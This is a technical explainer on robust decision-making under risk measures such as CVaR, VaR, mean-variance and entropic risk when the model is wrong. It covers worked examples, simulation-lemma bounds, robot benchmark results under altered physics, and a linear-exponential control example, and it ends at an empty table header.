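# Robust decisions under risk measures such as CVaR and mean-variance when the model is wrong

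## Policies, models and measures of risk

Robust risk-averse decision-making is a branch of optimisation and control theory that studies choices that must withstand both bad luck and a faulty model of the world. A robot controller, a treatment plan or a trading program relies on a model of each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and this model rarely matches the world exactly. Robust optimisation guards against the mismatch by preparing for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. In most of its theory, a plan is judged by its average result.

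An average can hide bad outcomes for a minority. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. A doctor may reasonably prefer a milder treatment that is slightly less effective for most. Risk measures express such preferences by turning a distribution of outcomes into one number. The expected value is the simplest risk measure.

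### Decisions in several steps

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel. The kernel gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Given the current state and action, the next state is independent of earlier states and actions.

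A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. In general the rule may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may involve a lottery. A stationary policy depends on the current state alone. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted total is the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. R is random even when the policy and the kernel are fixed, because the sequence of states is random. The risk-neutral objective is the expected value of R. Some papers use losses or costs instead of returns, which flips the signs and turns maxima into minima.

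The nominal model is the model used to compute or train the policy. Model misspecification is a difference between the nominal model and the process that generates the outcomes.

### How a model goes wrong

The simplest cause of model error is too little data. An engineer who estimates a kernel by counting logged transitions gets rough estimates after twenty visits to a state and much better ones after twenty thousand. Grand-Clément points out that a policy optimal for the estimated kernel may do badly under other kernels, even nearby ones. The natural remedy is to put an interval around each estimated probability, narrower where there are more observations, and look for a policy that performs well for every kernel inside the intervals.

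More data does not fix a model that cannot represent the true system. A simulator with frictionless joints stays wrong about a robot with friction, however much data is used to fit it. Statistical intervals can mislead in this case because, as data accumulates, they shrink around the best frictionless approximation.

A model that fits well may also go out of date. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, recall that the Turner Review, a British regulator's report on the 2008 banking crisis, criticised excessive reliance on a single probabilistic model derived from past observations. Banking rules then added a "stressed" calculation based on periods of financial turmoil. A difference between training and deployment is generally called distributional shift. It can arise even when the world has not changed. Rigter uses the term for cases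 where a policy optimised on a model learned from a fixed dataset leads to situations the dataset does not cover, where the model is inaccurate.

Bad luck differs from model error because it remains even when the model is perfect. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness within a model, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right. Data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Standard robust optimisation maximises the worst-case expected return, so it is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter considers this neutrality natural for a policy that will run many times, since good and bad runs then average out. A risk measure applied to a single nominal model penalises bad luck and appears to take the probabilities as given. The mathematics of coherent measures, covered below,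 shows why this appearance is partly misleading.

### One bet and five ways to score it

Suppose a decision-maker must choose once between two options. The safe one pays 5. Under the nominal model, the risky one pays 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 20 with probability 0.05. All the figures below depend on these probabilities. The risky option has a mean of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so a risk-neutral decision-maker takes it.

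Value-at-risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines it for returns as the largest z for which the probability of an outcome below z is at most α. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the bet's outcomes consists of the loss, which has probability 0.05, and another 0.05 from the good outcome of 10. VaR is therefore 10, and it would still be 10 if the loss were 20,000.

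Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average over the worst share α. Half of the bet's worst tenth is −20 and half is 10, so CVaR is −5. Discrete outcomes need some care here, because the boundary of the tail can cut through a single outcome, as it does in this bet. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, handle the cut with a correction term. With v for the VaR, and with signs set for returns, their formula is

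CVaR(X) = (1/α) · { E(X · 1{X ≤ v}) + v · (α − P(X ≤ v)) }.

The indicator 1{X ≤ v} equals 1 when X is at most v and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the part of the boundary outcome that lies outside the tail. For the bet this gives 10 × (8.5 + 10 × (0.1 − 1)) = −5. Simply averaging every outcome at or below VaR would incorrectly give 8.5, the plain mean, since both outcomes are at or below 10.

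Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute CVaR without knowing VaR first. They worked with losses, for which the formula is a minimisation over a threshold. For returns it becomes

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E(max(z − X, 0)) }.

CVaR can be computed by choosing a threshold z to maximise z minus 1/α times the average shortfall below z. For the bet, z = 5 gives −7.5, and the best choice, z = 10, gives 10 − 10 × (0.05 × 30) = −5. The best threshold is the VaR, so the same calculation gives both measures. The formula is very useful in practice because, with sampled scenarios and a portfolio whose return is linear in its holdings, finding the portfolio with the best CVaR becomes a linear programme. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions and labelled the level β = 1 − α, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here. Acerbi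 and Tasche showed that the threshold formula and the tail formula agree for discrete distributions too.

Mean-variance utility, which comes from the portfolio theory Harry Markowitz published in 1952, is the expected return minus a multiple c of the variance. The bet has a variance of 115 − 72.25 = 42.75, so with c = 0.05 its utility is 6.36, still above the safe option's 5. The safe option ranks higher once c exceeds about 0.082. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that when losses are normally distributed and a required average return is binding, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio. This result does not cover the bet, whose rare large loss makes its distribution far from normal.

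The last measure is entropic risk. For returns it is

−(1/λ) · log E(exp(−λX)), with λ > 0.

The exponential gives disproportionate weight to large losses. As λ falls to zero, the measure approaches the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome. For small λ, it is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, which is mean-variance with c = λ/2. This approximation is poor for this bet at λ = 0.1. The entropic value is 3.30, well below the 6.36 from mean-variance with c = 0.05, and the safe option ranks higher.

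| Objective | Safe option | Risky option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 8.5 | Risky |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 10 | Risky |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | −5 | Safe |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 5 | 6.36 | Risky |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 5 | 3.30 | Safe |

The choice of α matters as much as the choice of measure. For any α of 0.05 or more, the CVaR of the risky option is 10 − 1.5/α. This exceeds 5 when α is above 0.3, so a decision-maker who averages over the worst 40% of outcomes (α = 0.4) chooses the risky option.

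### Coherence and the models inside a risk measure

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. For returns, where a higher value is better, they come to this:

- Monotonicity: an option that pays at least as much as another in every scenario has at least as high a value.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value by that amount.
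- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the value, and likewise for any other scale.
- Diversification (subadditivity, when one counts losses): the value of two positions held together is at least the sum of their separate values.

CVaR has all four properties, and Acerbi and Tasche showed that this also holds for discrete distributions. The bet alone shows that every other measure in the table, except the mean, lacks at least one of them.

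VaR can penalise diversification. At α = 0.06, splitting the stake evenly between two independent copies of the bet worsens VaR from 10 to −5, because the chance that at least one copy loses is 0.0975, which exceeds α. Yet the chance of losing the full 20 falls to 0.0025, and CVaR at the same level improves from −15 to about −5.6.

Mean-variance utility violates monotonicity. With c = 1, the bet scores 8.5 − 42.75 = −34.25, lower than the −20 for a certain loss of 20, even though the bet never pays less than −20 and nearly always pays 10.

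Under entropic risk, scaling all the payments equally can change which option is preferred. At λ = 0.05 the bet is worth 6.79, more than the safe 5. If all the payments double, the bet is worth 6.60, less than the safe 10. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable position remains acceptable at any multiple of its size, but Föllmer and Weber call that property questionable from a financial point of view. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, which includes entropic risk.

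The link between risk and model error is a theorem about coherent measures, known as the dual representation. When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure ρ has the form

ρ(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q(X),

where 𝒬 is a fixed set of probability distributions. A coherent measure is thus a worst-case expectation over reweighted versions of the nominal distribution. For CVaR at level α, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome by a weight of at most 1/α. At α = 0.1 the limit is ten, so the probability of losing 20 can rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and the worst-case mean is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5. Someone who maximises CVaR at this level makes the same choice as a risk-neutral person who fears that any outcome may be up to ten times as likely as the model implies.

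Entropic risk has a similar form with a penalty in place of a hard limit:

min over Q of { E_Q(X) + (1/λ) · KL(Q, P) }.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q · log(q/p) over the outcomes. It grows as Q moves away from the nominal distribution P. For the bet at λ = 0.1, the minimising Q gives the loss a probability of about 0.51. Föllmer and Weber interpret the distributions in such formulas as plausible models, with the penalty determining how seriously each is taken.

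In this sense, caution about bad luck can also protect against a wrong model, but the protection is limited. An outcome with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero under every reweighting, so neither CVaR nor entropic risk accounts for a loss of 30 in this bet. The size of the set of reweightings also depends on α or λ, which reflect a taste for caution rather than evidence about how wrong the model might be.

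### Risk over several steps

With several steps there is a choice about where to apply the measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total return of a run. Nested risk applies it afresh at every step to the value of what follows. Without discounting, this is

ρ(r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + …))),

where each inner ρ is conditional on the state reached so far. For the expectation the two coincide. For CVaR they do not, and Rigter has a small example in costs. Two fair coin flips lead to four equally likely end states, of which the two most expensive cost 4 and 2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the runs and equals 3. Nested CVaR takes the worst half at each flip, which leaves only the run with two bad flips, and equals 4. Nested risk compounds caution in this way at every step, so it can be much more conservative than the stated α suggests.

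Nested risk permits dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards, one step at a time, with a value for each state, but static risk generally does not. Hau and colleagues note that under static VaR or CVaR there may be no optimal policy that is stationary or deterministic, and the reweighting in the dual form acts on entire runs. However, the value of nested risk can depend on when the rewards arrive as well as on the distribution of their total. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic risk and its two limiting cases, the mean and the worst outcome, avoid this dependence on timing.

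### The robust problem

An ambiguity set 𝒫 is the set of models against which a robust method protects, for instance all kernels whose entries lie within some distance ε of the estimates. The robust problem under a risk measure is to find the policy π that attains

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(R(π, P)).

The problem is a standard robust MDP when ρ is the expectation, and an ordinary risk-averse problem when 𝒫 contains only the nominal kernel. When ρ is coherent and 𝒫 is larger, the problem has two minima, one over kernels and one inside ρ over reweightings of the outcomes each kernel produces.

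The difficulty of the problem depends on the shape of 𝒫. Grand-Clément proves that for a general set, even finding the worst-case expected return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The usual remedy is to use a rectangular set, in which the worst kernel can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. Dynamic programming then works again for the expected return, under mild further conditions.

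The same work gives an example in which memory helps when the agent is unsure of the model, but not when outcomes are random with known probabilities. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action is which. The ambiguity set contains only the two possible arrangements, and the true one stays fixed throughout a run. The set is rectangular by state, since only the starting state has uncertain transitions, but memory still helps because the set is not convex and leaves out every mixture of the two arrangements. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to the starting state, and with γ = 0.9 its worst-case expected return is 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe where the action leads, and then repeat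 that action or switch permanently, which gives a worst-case expected return of 4.29. If the agent instead knows that either action leads to the good state with probability one half, independently at every visit, then every policy has an expected return of 2.37, with or without memory.

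## Simulated robots tested under changed physics: why performance falls

A simulator lets experimenters train a policy under one set of physical conditions, freeze it and run it under another, so they know exactly how wrong the nominal model is. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *RobustRLlib* on 23 reinforcement learning algorithms, which improve a policy through trial and error or from recorded data. Six are standard, and the other 17 are designed to be robust. Two of those 17 are also designed to keep a safety cost within a budget.

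The main tasks involve walking, hopping and running robots, a robot hand that opens a door, an arm that reaches for a target, mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander. Further tests use a humanoid robot, an arm that pulls open a drawer, and a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements). Chen and colleagues changed six things: the dynamics (such as gravity, friction or motor strength), the observations, the actions, the reward signal, the timing, and the scene (for instance, by moving the goal). A change in gravity alters the transition kernel directly. A delay is more awkward because the next state then depends on a command from an earlier step, which the nominal MDP leaves out.

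### How much performance the robots lost

The largest test ran 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, grouped into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. On most tasks, a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100.

Robust training helped at every level, but its lead over standard training shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, as scores fell in both groups. One likely reason is that training covered a narrow range of conditions. On the walking tasks, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics at random during training (covered in a later section), used multiples between 0.9 and 1.1. The mildest test is at the edge of that range, and the other three are outside it.

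Part of the lead arises because some robust algorithms build on a stronger base algorithm, so Chen and colleagues also compared robust algorithms with their own bases. The two families that learn online, by interacting with a simulator, scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher than their bases. For the three offline families, which learn from a fixed dataset, the differences were 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1 points, and the 95% intervals for the last two include zero. The 5.5-point gain may overstate the benefit of robustness, because two of the three algorithms behind it trained for about five million steps, while their base trained for two million.

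Combined disturbances lowered performance more than any single one. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline algorithms on a hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object, applying several realistic disturbances at once. Both algorithms fell below half of their normal scores. Of the single disturbances, changed dynamics lowered scores most on both tasks. A delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) cut the hopping robot's score by about two thirds.

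The size of a change was a poor predictor of how far performance fell. The vision-language-action model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a brightness change seven times as large barely reduced performance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu et al., 2025), an earlier benchmark, also found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms.

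### Transfer to real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of policies that were trained entirely in simulation and then run on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot (ten trials). Each task had a limit on a safety cost. Policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. Policies trained with SPiDR, the method the paper introduces, stayed within it on both machines.

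SPiDR adds one step to domain randomisation. Whenever the policy acts, the program feeds the same state and action to several simulators with different physics and measures how much their predicted next states vary. It adds a multiple of that variance to the safety cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ widely. On the race car, this penalty also improved the main objective, because faster policies tended to overshoot the target.

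As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an earlier algorithm that applies a coherent risk measure to uncertainty about the next state. With RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. RAMU ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The two methods also performed about equally on one set of simulated benchmarks. Still, the Go1 result shows that including a risk measure in the training objective does not by itself ensure that a policy will work safely in the real world.

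Disagreement among simulators does not reveal errors caused by an effect they all leave out. SPiDR's safety guarantee therefore assumes that the mismatch between the simulators and reality is bounded. Still, SPiDR was the only method to respect the limit in a simulated race-car test where the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test environment. Chen and colleagues later found a similar result with the drawer. Domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened it in about 99.6% of episodes, but domain randomisation stayed within the joint-limit budget in none of them and SPiDR in 84%. The two papers share an author, Laixi Shi, so the second result is not fully independent confirmation.

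### Small errors add up

The simulation lemma bounds the harm that an error in the kernel can do to the expected return of a fixed policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the nominal kernel P̂ and the true kernel P differ by at most ε in total variation, meaning that they never disagree by more than ε about the probability of any set of next states. Write V̂(s) and V(s) for the policy's expected returns from state s under the two kernels. The immediate reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the next state s′:

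V̂(s) − V(s) = γ · { [E_P̂ V̂(s′) − E_P V̂(s′)] + E_P[V̂(s′) − V(s′)] }.

The first bracket averages one function, V̂, under two kernels. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the bracket is at most ε/(1 − γ). The last term is at most Δ, the largest difference between V̂ and V in any state. Hence Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which rearranges to

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. An error of ε = 0.001 can shift the expected return by up to 9.9. An error of 0.01 can shift it by up to 99, so the bound excludes almost none of the possible values.

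Actual losses can come close to the bound when the model error is small. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step while it stays upright and nothing after a fall. In the nominal model it never falls, so its discounted return is 100 with γ = 0.99. If it really falls with probability ε at each step, its expected return is 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.001 the return is 91.0, a loss of 9.0 against the bound of 9.9. For ε = 0.01 it is 50.3, roughly half the nominal return. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a version of the lemma whose constants cannot be improved. This tighter bound grows less than in proportion to ε, as do the losses in this example.

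Papers disagree about whether the error grows linearly or quadratically with the horizon, mostly because they count it differently. The *Survey* counts two factors of 1/(1 − γ) and calls the growth quadratic. One of those factors is the largest possible return, and as a share of that return the error grows linearly, which is how *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it. For runs of fixed length, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a version without discounting, in which the distributions of states after H steps differ by at most Hε or 1, whichever is smaller. The walking tasks in RobustRLlib last up to 1,000 steps, so an error ε of 0.001 per step is enough for the bound to reach its maximum of 1.

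Total variation is a poor measure of model error for robots, however. A deterministic simulator with slightly wrong gravity predicts a next state close to the true one but not identical. The two predictions do not overlap, so ε equals 1 and the lemma is useless, even if the robot's foot is only a millimetre out of place. The *Note* similarly suggests that long predictions go wrong mainly because the one-step errors are not the kind the theory needs, rather than because they accumulate.

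The Wasserstein distance takes closeness into account. It is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. As and colleagues prove that the real safety cost is at most the simulated cost plus

γL/(1 − γ) × the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states,

where the average covers the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99L, and L itself is large for a robot at the limit of its balance, where a small displacement decides whether it falls. Chen and colleagues explain the cost of delay in much the same way: a hopping robot that reacts late falls over instead of merely slowing down. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning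 Agents*, derive a comparable bound for their own measure of suboptimal actions, in which the Wasserstein distance between kernels is multiplied by the square of the horizon. Their experiments on two small grid worlds agree that changed environments do harm and that domain randomisation helps.

### The best-looking action is often an overrated one

The lemma takes the policy as given, but an optimiser searches for high predicted values, and a prediction can be high by mistake. If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.54 on average. With a hundred options, the average overestimate rises to about 2.51, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Portfolios built from estimated returns have the same problem, as a later section shows.

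If the options are equally good, the optimiser's choice falls short of its estimate, but no other option would have been better. If they differ, an error can make the optimiser choose a worse option over a better one. When every estimate is within ε of the truth, the chosen option is worth at least its estimate minus ε. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, which is at least the best true value minus ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* applies this bound to choosing among simulated candidates.

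Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, point out that learned simulators tend to predict rewards less accurately for rare, risky actions than for common ones, and that small errors can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose ten actions are equally good, but the reward estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth, which is rarely tried. The optimiser picks the rare action about 44% of the time, and when it does, it overestimates that action's reward by about 0.9 on average. A low average error across actions hides this problem, because the optimiser favours actions whose rewards are greatly overestimated.

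### The policy leaves familiar ground

A model can fit its training data well and still be inaccurate in the states that a new policy visits. An error of 0.5 in a region that supplies 0.1% of the data adds only 0.0005 to the average error on that data. A policy that spends 20% of its time in the region incurs an average error of at least 0.1, or 200 times as much. For this reason the *Survey* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, with an extra term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. It also reports that some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model to limit the buildup of errors.

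Changed physics can put a robot in unfamiliar states even when its policy is fixed. A shove or a delayed command, for example, puts a hopping robot into postures it rarely or never encountered in training, where it may respond poorly. Training it to be more cautious does not necessarily expose it to those postures. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline robust algorithms gained little partly because their fixed datasets contained few of the disturbances used in the tests.

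### The bet with the wrong odds

The scores above are averages over runs. The results change when bad outcomes get extra weight, because a risk measure depends heavily on rare events, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the true probability of loss in the previous section's bet, which pays 10 or loses 20, is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The last column of the table gives the loss probability above which the safe option, which pays 5, is better.

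| Objective | Value at 0.05 | Value at 0.10 | Change | Safe option better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 7 | −1.5 | 16.7% |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −5 | −20 | −15 | 1.7% |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 6.36 | 2.95 | −3.41 | 7.0% |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 3.30 | −0.68 | −3.98 | 3.4% |

CVaR moves ten times as far as the mean because the loss now fills all of the worst tenth of outcomes instead of half. CVaR cannot get any worse after that, so raising the probability of the loss further, to 0.20, lowers the mean by another 3 and leaves CVaR at −20. VaR looks stable because it stays at 10 up to a probability of 0.10, but at any higher probability it drops to −20.

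A large error in the value does not always lead to a wrong choice. The CVaR decision-maker picks the safe option at either probability, so the 15-point error does not affect its choice. The risk-neutral decision-maker correctly takes the bet both times. Only the mean-variance decision-maker chooses wrongly, accepting a bet that seems to be worth 6.36 but is really worth 2.95, less than the safe option's 5.

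With CVaR, a model error can lead to the wrong choice at lower loss probabilities. If the model gives the loss a probability of 1%, the bet has a CVaR of 7 and looks better than the safe option. If the true probability is 3%, the bet's CVaR is 1 and the safe option is better. Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. After 100 observations, an estimate of a probability near the 1.7% threshold has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

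The protection against wrong probabilities that follows from CVaR's dual representation covers only the mean, so it doesn't conflict with this result. CVaR itself is already −20 at a loss probability of 0.10. Maximising CVaR therefore protects the average against a faulty model, but anyone who cares about the tail itself still needs protection against errors in the tail.

### How far a risk measure can move

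The factor of ten in the bet is an instance of a general bound. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the nominal and true distributions of the return. In the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, CVaR is the maximum over z of z minus 1/α times the average shortfall below z. For a fixed z, moving an outcome by one unit changes the shortfall by at most one unit. The average shortfall therefore changes by at most W, and the quantity to be maximised by at most W/α. If two functions of z are never more than W/α apart, their maxima are no further apart either. Hence

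|CVaR(X) − CVaR(Y)| ≤ W/α.

The mean moves by at most W. In the bet, the correction shifts a probability of 0.05 over a distance of 30, so W = 1.5 and the limit for CVaR is 15, which equals the change in the table. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same inequality, and *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) uses this kind of continuity to control the error of risk estimates from samples. The factor 1/α is also the cap on the weights in the dual representation, so a smaller α allows for more model error but also makes the result more sensitive to it.

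Very rare disasters can do harm out of proportion to their probability. Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 0 with certainty, but a loss of 1,000 has probability 0.0001. The mean is then wrong by 0.1, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is wrong by 1. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a general limit on the error in CVaR when a share ε of the distribution is faulty. If the average squared outcome is bounded, this error can shrink as slowly as √ε/α. Making the faulty share a hundred times smaller may therefore make the error only ten times smaller.

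For the variance, the width of the range of outcomes takes the place of 1/α. The variance is the minimum over m of E((X − m)²). If all outcomes lie in an interval of width B, the best m lies there too, and moving an outcome by one unit within the interval changes its squared distance from m by at most 2B. The argument about maxima works for minima as well, so the variance moves by at most 2BW, and mean-variance utility with coefficient c by at most

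(1 + 2cB) · W.

For the bet, B = 30 and c = 0.05, so the factor is 4 and the limit is 6. The actual change is 3.41. If all payments were ten times larger and c stayed the same, the factor would be 31. If outcomes are unbounded, no fixed factor exists, because the square of an outcome changes faster the further the outcome is from zero.

The bound for CVaR combines readily with the simulation lemma. Take nested CVaR and a policy that chooses one action in each state. The derivation goes through as before, except that swapping one kernel for the other can now change the risk-adjusted value of the next state by ε/(α(1 − γ)) instead of ε/(1 − γ). The result is

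Δ ≤ γε/(α(1 − γ)²).

The tail factor enters only once, however long the run, but it can still cause a large drop in value. For the robot that falls with probability 0.001 per step, nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats the probability as 0.01. The true nested CVaR value is then 50.3 instead of the nominal 100, whereas the expected return drops only to 91.0.

### When a small model error guarantees a small loss

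The bound just derived needs kernels that are close in total variation. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, study a more general setting with continuous states and nested coherent risk measures, applied to costs. They bundle the kernel, the costs, the available actions, the discount factor and the degree of caution into one parameter, and ask whether a small change in it can cause a jump in the best achievable value. It cannot, if these conditions hold:

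- Costs are bounded and vary continuously with the state, the action and the parameter.
- The set of available actions is compact and varies continuously, and so does the discount factor, which stays below a limit smaller than 1.
- The probability of every set of next states varies continuously, and the kernel has a density.
- At each step the risk measure depends on the past only through the current state, and its set of reweightings varies continuously.

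The condition on the kernel is stricter than the one for expected values, and it excludes deterministic simulators. In such a simulator, a slight change in gravity moves the predicted next state, so the probability of landing exactly on the old prediction drops from 1 to 0. Adding random noise with a smooth density removes the problem. Shao and colleagues verify that CVaR is continuous for non-negative costs with continuous distribution functions. The two-outcome bet has a discontinuous distribution function, so this result does not cover it, but the W/α bound does.

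The best policy can change abruptly even when the best value changes continuously. In the bet, raising the estimated loss probability slightly past about 1.7% switches the CVaR-optimal choice from risky to safe. The switch is harmless because the two options are worth almost the same at that point. If the estimate is 1.6% but the true probability is 1.8%, the bet's CVaR is 4.6 instead of the predicted 5.2, and taking the bet loses 0.4 compared with the safe option.

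Continuity also gives no rate: it promises that the change in value vanishes with the model error, but not how small the error has to be. Shao and colleagues do derive an explicit rate, under a further condition that is hard to meet. When the available actions are the same everywhere, it requires

γ(1 + K) < 1,

where K limits how far the reweighted distributions of the next state can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the state, action or parameter. At γ = 0.99, K must be below about 0.01. A robot that stays where it is, apart from a little random noise, already has a K of at least 1, and the condition then demands a discount factor below 0.5.

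## A linear controller with an exponential cost

The bounds above limit how much a fixed policy can lose when the model is wrong, but they don't show whether optimizing a cautious objective produces a policy that loses less. Control theorists found the first link between caution and robustness in linear systems, where the same formula describes both a cautious controller and one designed for an adversarial change in the model.

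### The ordinary controller ignores the noise

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and u a steering correction. The next position is

x′ = x + u + w,

where w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance v. The cost is ½u² + ½x′², so both steering and straying are expensive. Its expected value is

½u² + ½(x + u)² + ½v,

and u = −x/2 minimises it. The variance adds a constant to the cost but has no effect on the best action. An engineer can therefore solve the problem as if there were no noise, a property called certainty equivalence.

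When the controller observes the full state, the continuous-time version of this design is guaranteed to tolerate sizeable errors in the strength and timing of its actuator. In practice the controller often has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and in 1978 John Doyle showed with a two-state counterexample that the guarantee then disappears. In his example, an actuator about 6% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable when both design parameters are 1, and an error of about 0.01% is enough when both are 10,000.

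### What the exponential changes

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the expected cost E(C) by the expected exponential of the cost. Minimising E(exp(λC)) with λ > 0 is the same as minimising the entropic risk, which for costs is

(1/λ) · log E(exp(λC)).

For the vehicle, a Gaussian integral turns this into

½u² + (x + u)² / (2(1 − λv)) − (1/(2λ)) · log(1 − λv),

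provided that λv < 1. The best action is now

u = −x / (2 − λv).

With v = 1 and λ = 0.5, the correction grows from 0.5x to 0.667x. The controller is still linear, but the size of its correction now depends on the noise variance. Jacobson proved that both features hold for linear systems in general, and that the same controllers solve certain quadratic games without noise. In the risk-averse case, the opponent chooses the disturbances to raise the cost.

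The cautious controller's stronger correction helps against model errors that make the system harder to control, but does worse under others. If the vehicle really drifts outwards, so that x′ = 1.5x + u + w, the ordinary controller's cost is 0.625x² and the cautious one's is 0.569x², leaving out the constant ½v here and below. If the model is correct, the cautious controller's cost is 11% higher (0.278x² against 0.25x²). If the vehicle tends to return to the centre by itself, with x′ = 0.5x + u + w, the cautious controller overcorrects and its cost is almost twice the ordinary controller's.

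### The adversary who pays for changing the odds

Section 1 gave the dual form of entropic risk for returns. For costs it reads

(1/λ) · log E_P(exp(λC)) = max over Q of { E_Q(C) − (1/λ) · KL(Q, P) }.

On the right, an adversary replaces the nominal distribution P by any distribution Q, but pays 1/λ for each unit of KL divergence (also called relative entropy). Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof. Let Z = E_P(exp(λC)) and define a new distribution by

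Q\*(w) = P(w) · exp(λC(w)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives C = (1/λ) · { log Z + log(Q\*/P) }. Averaging this under an arbitrary Q and subtracting the adversary's payment leaves

E_Q(C) − (1/λ) · KL(Q, P) = (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(Q, Q\*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q = Q\*, and the maximum is (1/λ) · log Z, the entropic risk.

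The simplest example is a cost of w²/2 with standard normal noise w. The expected cost is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, E(exp(w²/4)) equals √2, so the entropic cost is 2 · log √2 = 0.693. Multiplying the normal density by exp(w²/4) and normalizing gives the adversary's density, which is normal with variance 1/(1 − λ) = 2. The expected cost under it is 1. Its KL divergence from the original density is ½(2 − 1 − log 2) = 0.153, and dividing by λ gives a penalty of 0.307. The expected cost minus the penalty is 1 − 0.307 = 0.693, which equals the entropic cost.

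| λ | Worst-case variance | Expected cost under it | Adversary's payment | Entropic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
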